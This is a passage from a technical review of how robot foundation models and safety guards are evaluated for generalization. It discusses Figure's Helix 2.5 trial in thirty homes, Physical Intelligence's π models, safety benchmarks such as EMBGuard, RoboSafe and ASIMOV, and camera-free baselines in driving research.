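With five objects and $p = 0.9$, the same robot scores 90% under the first rule and 59% under the second.

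A demonstration leaves most of these questions open. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids tidying a bedroom in under two minutes, opening doors, hanging up clothes and putting away headphones. Like Figure's dishwasher run, the video doesn't show how often the robots succeed, because a success on the first attempt looks the same as a success on the fortieth. In a measured trial, the team must fix the number of attempts beforehand and count every failure.

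### π0.5 and the cost of a new home

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* reported trials in homes absent from the model's training data. Mobile manipulators, which are robot arms on a moving base, attempted chores such as putting dishes in the sink, making a bed and clearing a bedroom floor. The training data combined about 400 hours from robots of this kind with data from other robots and the web. The company scored the trials by subtask, for example by the share of objects that reached the right place.

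The most useful part of the study is its control, a version of the model that Physical Intelligence trained on data from the test homes to see how well the robot would do in a familiar place. It then varied the number of other environments in the main model's training data. With about 100 environments, the main model did nearly as well as the control. The remaining failures therefore probably had more to do with the chores than with the unfamiliar rooms.

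Removing parts of the training data indicated where this ability came from. Without web data, the success rate on full cleaning tasks hardly changed (82% instead of 83%), but the rate on a test with unfamiliar kinds of objects fell from 94% to 74%. Without data from the stationary robots that the company had placed in many other homes, the success rate fell to 57% on the cleaning tasks and 31% on the object test. Web data seems to have helped the robot recognize new things, while robot data from many homes helped on both tests.

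The full model scored 94% on the test that the company calls out-of-distribution and 83% on the one it calls in-distribution. The company describes the first test as moving a named object into a drawer and the second as full cleaning tasks. Unfamiliar objects are very unlikely to have made the work easier, so the higher score probably reflects easier chores. The GigaBrain-0.7 results have the same problem, except that here the mismatch in difficulty makes the robot look better.

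### π0.7: following instructions in other people's kitchens

A year later, Physical Intelligence mainly tested whether π0.7 follows instructions. The team used four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data and wrote 14 scenarios, each a sequence of three to six instructions such as rearranging items, opening furniture or wiping up a spill. The rooms were deliberately messy so that the robot couldn't guess the task from the image, as a policy can in most LIBERO scenes.

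π0.7 followed clearly more instructions than π0.5 and the intermediate model π0.6. The score is the share of all instructions that the robot followed correctly, so one pass through the 14 scenarios gives between 42 and 84 instructions to count. It is not the share of sequences that the robot finished without an error, which would be lower.

Physical Intelligence also wrote some deliberately odd instructions for objects on an office desk. All three models managed plain requests such as picking up the spoon, but π0.7 did better than its predecessors on requests like "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". It improved further with subgoal images, which are pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate 14-billion-parameter model generates these images while the robot works, so some of the understanding in these runs came from outside the VLA.

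Two tests reverse a pattern in the training data, where robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In one, the robot must put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub, with one point for each item. A policy that ignores the instruction and sorts as usual scores zero, so this is a clean test of whether the instruction has any effect. π0.7 did much better on it than the earlier models.

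The other reversal task is weaker evidence of generalization. The training data shows food going from the fridge to the microwave, and the robot must move a plate from the microwave to the fridge. Four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors, and the other two are for removing the plate and putting it in the fridge, so a robot that never touched the plate could still score 67%. The subgoal images were critical to success on this task, which suggests that the instruction alone often didn't override the direction learned in training.

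Another group of increasingly difficult tests changes the robot instead of the room. All the models transferred table setting well to a two-armed robot, using data on that task from several other kinds of robot. For putting a pouch in a backpack and nesting plastic containers, the data came only from large UR5e industrial arms, and the test used a smaller robot. π0.5 did poorly on these tasks, while π0.6 and π0.7 still did well. The hardest test moved a shirt-bagging task from the small two-armed robot to a single UR5e arm. Operators had the small robot hold a grocery bag open with one arm and fill it with the other. A single arm can't do both at once, and π0.7 instead picked up the shirts and placed them directly in the bag. This required it to change its movements to suit the new body, which color and lighting tests do not require.

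For longer tasks, the robot needed a person to give it the steps one at a time, as with the air fryer. Toasting a bagel, for example, takes up to five minutes and is scored out of seven points, from opening the toaster oven to serving the toast on a plate taken from an overhead cabinet. The team gave points for partial progress, so a robot that does everything except serve the toast still gets most of them.

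The company's summary figures, over 90% for many seen tasks and 60–80% for unseen ones, don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar rooms. To do that, the team would have needed to train a version of π0.7 in the same four kitchens and two bedrooms, as a control similar to the one used for π0.5.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty rented homes

Figure published a much larger home trial on 17 September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was "doing tasks without any new training". The robot was the Figure 03 humanoid, running the Helix 2.5 model.

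According to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed account on a Korean developer forum, Figure collected no data in the 30 homes, but it had fine-tuned the model for each of the three chores on data from other places. This produced three policies, each of which stayed fixed across all the homes. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* also stresses that "zero-shot" refers to the homes and objects, and that the robot had already trained on all three chores. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, describes the achievement as carrying learned skills over to unfamiliar homes and objects, which is closer to what Figure tested than the phrase "without any new training" may suggest.

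The toys, towels and bedding were also new. Figure obtained them separately before the trial, had an AI model check them for overlap with the fine-tuning data, and had people review the result. Testers used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in each home. Before each rollout, they scattered the toys, dropped the towels without controlling how they lay, and messed up the bed. They gave no partial credit, and if a person had to step in for safety, the rollout ended as a failure.

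The trial compared two versions of each policy. One started from random values and learned only from the fine-tuning data. The other first trained on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behavior, and then on the same fine-tuning data. PyTorchKR copied these counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | What counts as success | Time limit | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy living room | All 13–15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
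| Fold towels | All four folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the head, duvet spread flat | 1 minute per pillow and duvet side | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The reported 56% is correct, since 237 of 420 is 56.4%. Figure's text gives the baseline as 9%, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) also reports an improvement of 522%, which matches the reported 9% and 56%. The counts give about 577%, so the error slightly understates the improvement.

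Both percentages depend heavily on the all-or-nothing rule. If there were 14 toys and the robot handled each independently, a 40% chance of finishing would correspond to about 94% per toy, because $0.94^{14}$ is roughly 0.4. The baseline's 5% would correspond to about 81% per toy. An eightfold difference in finished rooms could therefore come from a difference of 13 percentage points in single pickups. Real pickups aren't independent (the robot may fail every time on a toy under the sofa), so these figures are rough. But they explain why tidying toys had the lowest success rate even though it involves no cloth. Neither percentage can be compared directly with π0.5's 83%, which includes credit for each subtask.

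The rule still suits a household robot, because a resident who comes home to a made bed with one pillow on the floor has to finish the job.

The comparison is fairly strong evidence that human data greatly helped Index perform trained chores in new homes. The two versions had the same network design, fine-tuning data and reset conditions, and 爱范儿 describes the evaluation as blind. The gap appears in all three chores.

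The trial is out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning data, but it is uncertain whether the same is true relative to Index, because the overlap check that Figure describes covers the fine-tuning data. 爱范儿 reports that no test chore made up more than 1.90% of the Index training data, but that share could still be many hours. 腾讯科技 says Index currently grows by about 35 minutes of human experience per second, or some 50,000 hours a day, and 1.90% of one day's growth would be over 900 hours. Helix 2.5 may therefore have learned from a very large number of people folding towels, perhaps including towels like those in the test.

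Helix 2.5 also differs from most systems in this field because it started from random weights and was pretrained only on Index, whereas its predecessor, Helix 02, started from a pretrained vision-language model. Its success in unfamiliar homes suggests that a model can do quite well there without knowledge from web text and images, at least on three chores it has practiced, and is not evidence that such knowledge helps.

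The trial doesn't measure how much the unfamiliar homes lowered the robot's success rate. The robot failed in 183 of 420 rollouts, but some of those failures would have happened in a home it knew. According to 爱范儿, Figure reports that Helix 2.5 used half as much task data as Helix 02 and had the same success rate across 30 new homes as Helix 02 had at a single site where Figure had collected data. That is encouraging, but the models differ in pretraining as well as in access to the site, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar homes. Figure could measure that effect by collecting data in a few of the rented homes, fine-tuning Helix 2.5 on it and repeating the same rollouts.

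极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported three days later that others in the field said the system doesn't generalize at all. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a policy that only replayed movements from its training sites could not have finished 237 chores in rooms with different beds, sofas and floors. The criticism is more convincing for new tasks, since nobody tested the robot on a chore it hadn't trained on.

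Adcock also posted four hours of video from the homes. This is far more than companies usually release, and it shows how the robot moves and recovers from mistakes. But it averages only 34 seconds for each of the 420 rollouts, so at normal speed it can include only a fraction of the trial. The evidence for the 56% comes from the counts, which are totals and don't show whether the failures were spread evenly or concentrated in a few difficult homes. The homes also can't all have had the same number of rollouts for each chore, because 140 rollouts of each chore don't divide evenly among 30 homes.

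### Planner models: the plan and the skills

When a planner model runs a robot, a success rate mixes two things that an unfamiliar room can affect separately:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{good plan}) \times P(\text{skills work} \mid \text{good plan})$$

Ahn and colleagues measured planning and execution separately for SayCan in 2022. In a mock kitchen, the system chose a suitable plan for 84% of instructions and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, it chose a suitable plan for 81% but carried out only 60%. Dividing execution by planning success gives the share of good plans that the robot completed, which fell from about 88% in the mock kitchen to 74% in the real one. Most of the loss came from the skill library, so a stronger language model would have recovered little of it.

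In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, kept the physical skills as simple as possible. Its robot was a vacuum cleaner that could drive, turn and take pictures. Language models had to use it to run errands around an office, such as finding a package that probably contained butter and delivering it to someone. Because the robot didn't have to grip anything, most failures can be attributed to the language model's planning. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble with planning multi-step routes and with social cues, such as waiting for the person to take the butter.

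People scored 95%, which shows that the errands were feasible, so the robot's body can't explain the models' low scores. Fine-tuning for embodied reasoning didn't raise the models' scores. However, the 40% score comes from language models of 2025, and planners have improved a great deal since.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), which is sometimes cited alongside such results, tested how much the language model Claude helped people program a robot. Two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them roboticists, programmed a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, one with Claude and the other without. The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks and the other team six, and the team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Claude helped people connect to the robot's sensors and write its software, but people remained in charge of the robot and could fix whatever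 went wrong, so the results are evidence about programming help rather than generalization. To test generalization in a planner model, a trial would have to let the model control the robot without human help, in a room that neither the model nor its helpers had prepared for.

### When outsiders run the trial

Figure and Physical Intelligence tested their own robots, chose the chores, trained the people who reset the scenes, and decided what to publish. A company can abandon a trial that is going badly, or drop a chore before the official count begins, without readers knowing. This doesn't imply that the numbers are wrong, and Figure's rules were strict.

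Academic groups have tried to remove this discretion. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues described a network of testers at seven universities who use the same kind of robot arm. Each tester chooses a scene and an instruction, then runs two policies on it without knowing which is which. The first study collected more than 600 such comparisons of seven policies and combined the testers' preferences into a ranking. Developers can't tune a policy to the tasks beforehand, because the testers make them up during the evaluation.

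Even if policy A usually beats policy B in a ranking, both may fail most of the time. Every RoboArena site uses the same arm, which is also the arm in the public DROID dataset, so the results provide much evidence about generalization to new scenes and requests but none about new robots.

*RoboChallenge* (2025) standardizes the test instead. Its organizers keep a set of robots, developers connect their policies over the internet, and staff with no stake in the result set up the same 30 tabletop tasks for everyone. This makes the scores comparable and hard to manipulate. But the organizers also supply demonstrations of those tasks for fine-tuning, so a good score mainly shows that a policy learns well from examples. The test is therefore independent but mostly in-distribution, whereas Figure controlled its own trial but held it in unfamiliar homes.

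### What a "new" home leaves unchanged

Thirty homes sound like thirty different worlds, but most of what defined the Helix 2.5 trial was the same in all of them.

| | What changed between homes | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Layout, floor, lighting, space around the bed | All in the Bay Area |
| Furniture | Bed height and frame, sofas, height and friction of the folding surface | A bed, a place to fold towels, a room to tidy |
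| Objects | Size, material and thickness | Toys, towels and bedding that Figure had obtained |
| Chores | How the objects lay at the start | Three chores, all in the fine-tuning data |
| Robot | Nothing | Figure 03, with one fixed policy per chore |
| People | Nothing that Figure reports | A company team that set up and judged the rollouts |

Homes in one region tend to have similar beds, appliances and room sizes, because people there buy from the same shops and builders. In a home where people sleep on futons that they fold away each morning, "make the bed" means different movements. Testing in only one region therefore seriously weakens a claim about homes in general, though it isn't a problem for a company that plans to sell robots only in California.

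The object types also limit the result. Figure varied the toys, but every object on the floor that counted toward the score was a toy for the basket. A policy that picks up everything within reach could do very well in this trial but badly in a family's living room, where the robot would have to leave the phone charger and the dog's bowl where they are. π0.7's trials in messy kitchens come closer to testing whether a robot can choose what to act on, since it had to pick one action out of many, but a person told it what to do at each step.

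A team can't test every combination of regions, chores, objects and robots, but it can test generalization much better by letting residents choose the chore, leaving their belongings where they are, and having someone outside the company score the trials. Some of the requests would then fall outside the fine-tuning data, as they will when customers own the robot. The team could report the success rate for those requests separately from the rate for chores involving towels, toys and beds.

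## Held-out hazards and threats

A household robot can cause a fire if it starts a microwave with a fork inside. Because such mistakes are dangerous, researchers test safety separately from ordinary chores, by showing a model a dangerous scene or giving it an unsafe instruction and checking how it responds. No training set can cover every danger in a home, so good results matter most on held-out threats, which are hazards, unsafe instructions or hostile situations of a kind that the developers kept out of training and tuning.

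### Recognizing, refusing and planning

Suppose someone asks a robot to microwave a chicken that is still in its foil. The robot has to recognize that the foil can start a fire, but it shouldn't refuse, because it can safely heat the chicken by taking the foil off first. If the person asks it to microwave the cat, it should refuse. Recognizing a hazard, finding a safe way to carry out a request, and refusing a harmful request are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

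*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured refusal and planning separately. The researchers used their framework, SAFEL, to test 13 language models on 942 written scenarios. A little over half were malicious commands, and the rest were ordinary requests with a hidden hazard. Twelve of the models refused between 82.8% and 99.1% of the malicious commands, and all 13 accepted every ordinary request. For each ordinary request, the models then had to write a plan in a formal language, and a program checked whether the plan reached the goal without skipping a safety step. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 44.75% of its plans succeeding. Llama 3.2-3B refused the most malicious commands, but none of its plans succeeded.

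Missing steps, such as not removing the foil, account for 34 of the 55.25 percentage points that o1 lost. Another 12.25 points come from grammar errors in the formal language, which don't show whether a plan is safe. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current planners. The gap between the two tests is still a good reason not to treat a high refusal rate as evidence of safe behavior.

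In a newer benchmark, *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a model can accept or refuse, but it can also ask a clarifying question, proceed under stated constraints, recover from a failure or hand the problem to a person. This separates whether a goal is acceptable from how the robot can pursue it safely.

### Three strengths of hold-out

Safety tests differ in how much they keep out of training, and each strength of hold-out supports a different claim.

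| What is new in the test | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of known hazards | Training includes plants above power strips, and the test has another plant above another power strip | The model recognizes new cases of the dangers on the developers' list |
| A whole category of hazard | Training includes no electrical hazards, and the test consists of them | The model recognizes some dangers that are missing from the list |
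| Whatever an adaptive opponent finds | A person or program studies the model's mistakes and searches for more | The model withstands this opponent at this level of effort |

Testing on new examples of known hazards is like testing on new seeds from a scenario generator. Holding out a whole category of hazards imitates deployment better, because any list of household dangers is incomplete. Deliberate attacks have no fixed list at all, since an attacker who fails can try something else, so a good score against known attacks doesn't establish resistance to the next one. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google's work on automated tests of this general kind, which continuously search for weaknesses in its robot models.

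SAFEL doesn't fit any row of the table because Son and colleagues trained no models, so they had no training set to hold hazards out of. The web data used to train the 13 models they tested may contain any of the dangers. One of those models, GPT-4o, also wrote the test scenarios. It drafted about 4,000, which automatic checks and human reviewers cut to 942. This filtering couldn't add dangers missing from GPT-4o's drafts, so the test probably underrepresents the dangers GPT-4o tends to miss.

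### The same guard with two scores

A guard, or guardrail, is a separate model that checks each action a robot proposes and can block it. Suppose a guard catches 95% of hazards in categories it was trained on and 40% in a category it wasn't. Its developers have scenes from seven equally common categories.

If researchers split the scenes at random, all seven categories appear in both training and test, and the guard scores about 95%. If they train on six categories and test on the seventh, it scores 40%. They can repeat this for each category and should then report all seven scores, because an average could hide a category in which the guard catches nothing. Testing on the held-out category together with the other six would also hide the problem, since the combined score is still 87%.

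Both scores are correct, and what they imply for a home depends on the share $u$ of real hazards that belong to categories missing from training. The guard will catch

$$R = 0.95\,(1 - u) + 0.40\,u$$

With $u = 10\%$, the guard misses about twice as many hazards (10.5% instead of 5%), even though $R$ only falls from 95% to 89.5%. More than half of the misses come from the unfamiliar tenth. A random split in effect sets $u$ to zero.

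The left-out category could also be harder. Developers can check this by training on it too, as Szot and colleagues did with LLaRP's three-object task. They also need to consider how different the categories are. Training a guard on fires may already prepare it fairly well for faulty wiring, so leaving out electrical hazards is a milder test than leaving out food contamination.

### What is new in EMBGuard's tests

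*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, May 2026) presented a guard that takes a picture and a proposed action, judges whether the action is risky, and names the type of risk and the hazard. The researchers defined seven categories, including fire, cuts and chemical exposure, and divided them into 24 patterns, such as water reaching live electrical parts. People wrote a few scenarios for each pattern and GPT-5.1 added variants, for a total of 2,400 scenarios.

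Choi and colleagues then varied the hazards and actions independently. Watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip is not, and neither is watering the plant once the power strip is gone. A guard therefore can't do well just by reacting to power strips. They used an image generator to draw the scenes, producing 15,100 image-action pairs, slightly more than half of them risky. They then fine-tuned two small vision-language models, with two and four billion parameters, on these pairs.

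They tested the guards on 563 further pairs from the same generator and on 329 pairs that they built by hand from photographs of their own homes and other surroundings. Both tests use the seven training categories, so neither holds out a category. The photographs do provide a real change of image source, and different scenarios. (An appendix calls the photographs in-distribution and the generated set out-of-distribution, which is the wrong way round given how the team made them.)

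Choi and colleagues also measured how similar the descriptions of test hazards are to those in the training data. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.85, only 9% of the photographed test hazards have a match in the training data, and they conclude that the vast majority of the hazards are new patterns. But at a threshold of 0.6, 90% have one. Neither number means much without knowing how similar two descriptions of the same hazard usually are. About 83% of the objects in the photographed hazards appear at least once in the training data.

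The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether an action was risky. The first row follows from the number of risky items in each test.

| Guard | 563 generated items | 329 photographed items |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "risky" | 63.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen-3-VL-4B, before training as a guard | 58.3% | 47.3% |
| EMBGuard-4B, the same model after training | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.1% | 55.8% |
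| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4% | 58.4% |

Training raised the score by 12.9 points on images from the generator used in training but by only 7.0 on photographs, so roughly half of the gain carried over. On the photographs, EMBGuard-4B was no more accurate than a guard that calls everything risky, and the commercial models were only slightly better. People scored 85.6% on a sample of 40 photographs, so the test is feasible.

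When EMBGuard-4B recognized that a photographed action was risky, it identified the right hazard only 14.6% of the time. This matters because the right precaution depends on the hazard. In a separate simulated test, planner models chose the right precaution 90.4% of the time when a guard had correctly named both the hazard and the type of risk, and 28.4% when it got both wrong.

The evidence therefore supports a modest claim about new examples of known hazards. Choi and colleagues could test the stronger claim with the data they already have by training the guard seven times, leaving out a different category each time. With models this small, that would take fairly little compute.

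### False alarms and the guard that refuses everything

Holding out a hazard category doesn't test generalization if researchers count only the hazards a guard catches. A guard that blocks every action would catch 100% of hazards in both familiar and held-out categories, so it would appear to generalize perfectly.

To rule this out, the test also needs harmless scenes. A guard that ignores the scene will, on average, flag the same share of hazards and harmless actions, whether it flags everything, nothing or a random 40%. If the guard in the example flags 40% of hazards in the new category and 5% of harmless actions involving the same kinds of objects, it has learned something that carries over to that category. If it flags 40% of both, it is guessing. Choi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 83.3% of harmless scenarios, so its detection of most of the risky ones may partly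 reflect a tendency to flag most scenarios.

*RoboSafe* (2025) shows how much the comparison can change once safe tasks are included. The RoboSafe guard uses a vision-language model to write small checks, such as whether there is a fork in the microwave, and a program runs them before the robot acts. The researchers tested it with three planner agents on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks with both unsafe and harmless instructions. Other, longer tasks require the robot to take a precaution along the way, such as turning off the stove in time. The table gives averages over the three agents, and the last row is true by definition.

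| Guard | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| AgentSpec, with fixed rules | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| ThinkSafe, a model that judges each action | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |
| Blocks everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ThinkSafe comes close to RoboSafe on unsafe tasks, but it let the agents complete only a quarter of the safe tasks, while RoboSafe lowered their completion rate by about seven percentage points. The safe tasks matter because a system that blocked everything would score best on unsafe tasks alone. The long tasks also avoid this problem, since a robot can't complete them by refusing. RoboSafe more than tripled the share of safe plans on the long tasks, although almost two thirds of the plans still failed.

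RoboSafe's hold-out is weak. The guard starts with a memory of eight examples from SafeAgentBench's training portion, and the test tasks come from the same benchmark. Eight examples can't cover every danger in the test, so some were probably missing from the memory, but the averages don't separate those from the dangers it covered. The guard also adds cases to its memory as it works, so later test tasks may benefit from earlier ones unless someone resets it.

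The researchers also chose the guard's underlying model and one of its settings by comparing results on SafeAgentBench's safe and unsafe tasks. With those choices, one of the three agents correctly refused 92.3% of unsafe instructions and completed 90.3% of safe tasks, the same scores as in the main results. The researchers therefore used test tasks to tune the guard, but this is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 89% against 24%.

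### How common hazards are

Test sets contain far more danger than most kitchens do. In EMBGuard's photographed test, 54% of the actions are risky. If a share $h$ of a robot's actions is hazardous, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,h}{r\,h + f\,(1 - h)}$$

Suppose the guard that catches 95% of familiar hazards also flags 5% of harmless actions. If half of the actions are hazardous, 95% of its alarms are correct. If one action in 1,000 is hazardous, fewer than 2% are. At that lower rate, over 10,000 actions, it would catch nine or ten familiar hazards and raise about 500 false alarms. If the hazards came from the unfamiliar category, it would catch four and still raise about 500 false alarms. A household would probably switch such a guard off.

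Choi and colleagues ran several guards on 59 simulated household tasks, each with exactly one risky step. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88.2% of the risky steps but also flagged 57.2% of the safe ones, and 22.2% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about one step in six was risky. If only one step in 1,000 were risky and the guard behaved the same way, about one alarm in 650 would be correct. EMBGuard-4B flagged 38.5% of the safe steps, fewer than Gemini but more than GPT-5.1, which flagged 29%.

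A safety paper should therefore report $r$ and $f$ separately, so that readers can apply the hazard rate they expect. That rate has to be estimated from data collected where the robot will work. A small test provides little evidence about very rare misses, even if it contains none.

### ASIMOV

Many of the hazards in Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark come from records of real accidents. The first version appeared in March 2025 with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google also trained its embodied-reasoning models on ASIMOV-type questions. A good score therefore shows at most that those models can handle new examples of a familiar kind of question.

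*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images. The scenarios and videos are based on reports from American emergency departments, such as one about a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth. The benchmark therefore depends less on the dangers a language model happens to think of, although models still turned the reports into test items. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. Judging how a proposed action would affect the danger was harder, and the best models reached 74%.

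The images test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. For example, a robot that can't lift more than 20 kilograms has to point to the objects it can safely lift. The models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 additional image-and-limit pairs, after which it broke the limits less often than any of the major models they tested. The 200 pairs were generated the same way as the test, so the improvement is evidence that the training helps with new examples of known limits, but not that it helps with kinds of limit missing from training.

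A violation means pointing to a forbidden object, so a model that points to nothing has a perfect violation rate of 0%. Jindal and colleagues checked for a related problem and found that the extra training had no statistically significant effect on how accurately the model points. Results on the videos need to be compared with those of a model that always answers "no" when asked about risk. That model would be right 67% of the time, because nobody is at realistic risk of injury in 193 of the 287 videos.

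The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic-v1, came out in July 2026 and tests a planner model that directs a VLA. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities the planner should have: refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits, triggering a protective stop when a person comes too close or the hardware fails, asking for help when an instruction is unclear, and keeping the VLA away from tasks that are infeasible or out-of-distribution. The last would make failures of generalization less dangerous, because a robot that detects an unfamiliar task can ask before trying it. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, likewise says that the benchmark measures whether the planner can predict if a task is possible. A planner that always asked for help would never expose the VLA to an unfamiliar task, so here too the score should be reported with the share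 of manageable tasks that the planner holds back.

Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 improves on earlier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In their tests, the model stopped a humanoid when someone approached and resumed work once the area was clear. They refer readers to a separate safety report for the new benchmark. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), describes the training data only as Gemini 3.5's data plus further datasets of embodied-reasoning tasks. Readers cannot tell from this whether any of the tested hazards were new to the model. In the card, Google DeepMind also tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work.

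## Baselines and ablations: what the comparison rules out

A robot may succeed often in unfamiliar conditions without generalizing, either because the test was easy or because the robot grips better than its predecessor in all conditions. Researchers rule out such explanations with two kinds of comparison. A baseline is a different system run on the same test, and it can be as simple as a hypothetical safety monitor that labels every action risky. An ablation is the same system with one part removed, such as an input or a portion of the training data.

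| Comparison | Rival explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| A policy without camera images, or without the instruction | A policy can pass without looking or listening |
| Replay of a recorded movement | The scenes vary so little that one fixed movement works |
| A copy of the nearest training demonstration | Each test closely resembles something in the training data |
| A specialist trained on the same task data | The task data was enough, and broad pretraining added nothing |
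| The previous model | Older systems could already do this |
| The same model without web pretraining | The ability came from robot data alone |
| A person operating the same robot | The robot's body, not the policy, causes the failures |

Replay takes the least work of these baselines. Researchers record one successful run, then send the same commands to the robot with the cameras off. This would be informative on standard LIBERO, where some policies followed nearly the same path even after the target object was gone. If replay succeeds in 60% of trials and a policy in 95%, only the 35-point difference is evidence that the policy reacts to the scene. Copying the nearest demonstration adds one step, searching the training data for the most similar opening image, and RADAR's retrieval already does this search.

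If a baseline does well without cameras, the test doesn't require them, but other policies may still use theirs. To find out whether a particular policy does, researchers have to test it without images. Fei and colleagues did the equivalent on LIBERO by removing instructions. The best-known example of both the baseline and the ablation comes from self-driving research.

### Driving without cameras

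nuScenes is a dataset of recorded drives. Developers commonly used it for open-loop tests, in which a planner proposes a path for the next three seconds and the score depends largely on how far the path strays from the one the human driver took. The car never follows the proposed path. In May 2023, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, reported that a small network with no camera or lidar input had an average error about 20% lower than planners that perceive the road. It received only data such as the car's velocity and past path.

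Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the car's past path from their network's input, because a human had driven it and it could reveal the correct plan. Their network still had an average error of 0.35 meters, compared with 0.46 for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD, two leading planners that received camera images as well as the car's motion. One reason for the low error is that 73.9% of the data shows cars driving straight ahead. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its plans hardly changed. Changing the speed it was given altered the plans a great deal, so VAD was relying on the car's motion much more than on the images.

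The cameras did help planned paths avoid the edge of the road, which the usual scores didn't measure. Li and colleagues found that the rate of planned paths hitting the edge was 2.93% for the network without cameras, 2.47% for VAD and 1.59% for UniAD.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests as fast and useful, and attributes their problems to the choice of test data and metrics. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduces a benchmark that addresses both. Its score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, and its designers removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading. That strategy scored 79% before the removal and 22% after, while human drivers scored 95% on the remaining scenes.

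This dealt with the old shortcut but left another. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored impressions of earlier drives past the same spot. These impressions can show a crosswalk, but not whether anyone is on it now.

| What the planner receives | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Its current velocity, which it maintains | 20.7 |
| The car's motion and a navigation command, in a small network | 66.4 |
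| The same inputs, in the stronger DrivoR planner | 72.9 |
| The same inputs plus memories of earlier drives | 91.1 |
| The same inputs plus current camera images | 93.7 |

DrivoR lost 20.8 points without cameras, and replacing them with memories recovered 18.2 of those points. This method is the closest published one to a nearest-demonstration baseline, although it retrieves up to ten memories and trains a planner to use them. It also needs the car's exact position, which NAVSIM doesn't normally supply. Löwens and colleagues tested camera-based planners on separate areas and found no evidence that they had memorized locations. Their result therefore points to a weakness in NAVSIM, which rarely requires a reaction to current traffic. Replacing the cameras with memories lowered performance much more on Bench2Drive, where the car follows its own plans and the scene responds.

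*DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) reports a NAVSIM score of 91.3 for a driving VLA, only 0.2 points above the 91.1 of a planner that never saw the scene. The same paper still reports nuScenes results, but with the car's motion data disabled. In November, *VLG-Drive* (2026) added tests in which the planner's choices change the scene, because NAVSIM does not allow this.

Whether a model appears to use its cameras can depend on how it is tested. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed, blurred or scrambled the images given to a three-billion-parameter driving VLA and found that the model's dependence on them differed between open-loop nuScenes and an interactive simulator. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that the earlier findings don't settle whether a model fails to register a hazard or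 registers it without acting on it.

Blanking an input is most informative when performance doesn't change. If performance falls, the policy may have relied on the missing information, or an all-black image may have disrupted it. Retraining the policy without cameras avoids this ambiguity but takes more compute.

### Specialists and pretraining

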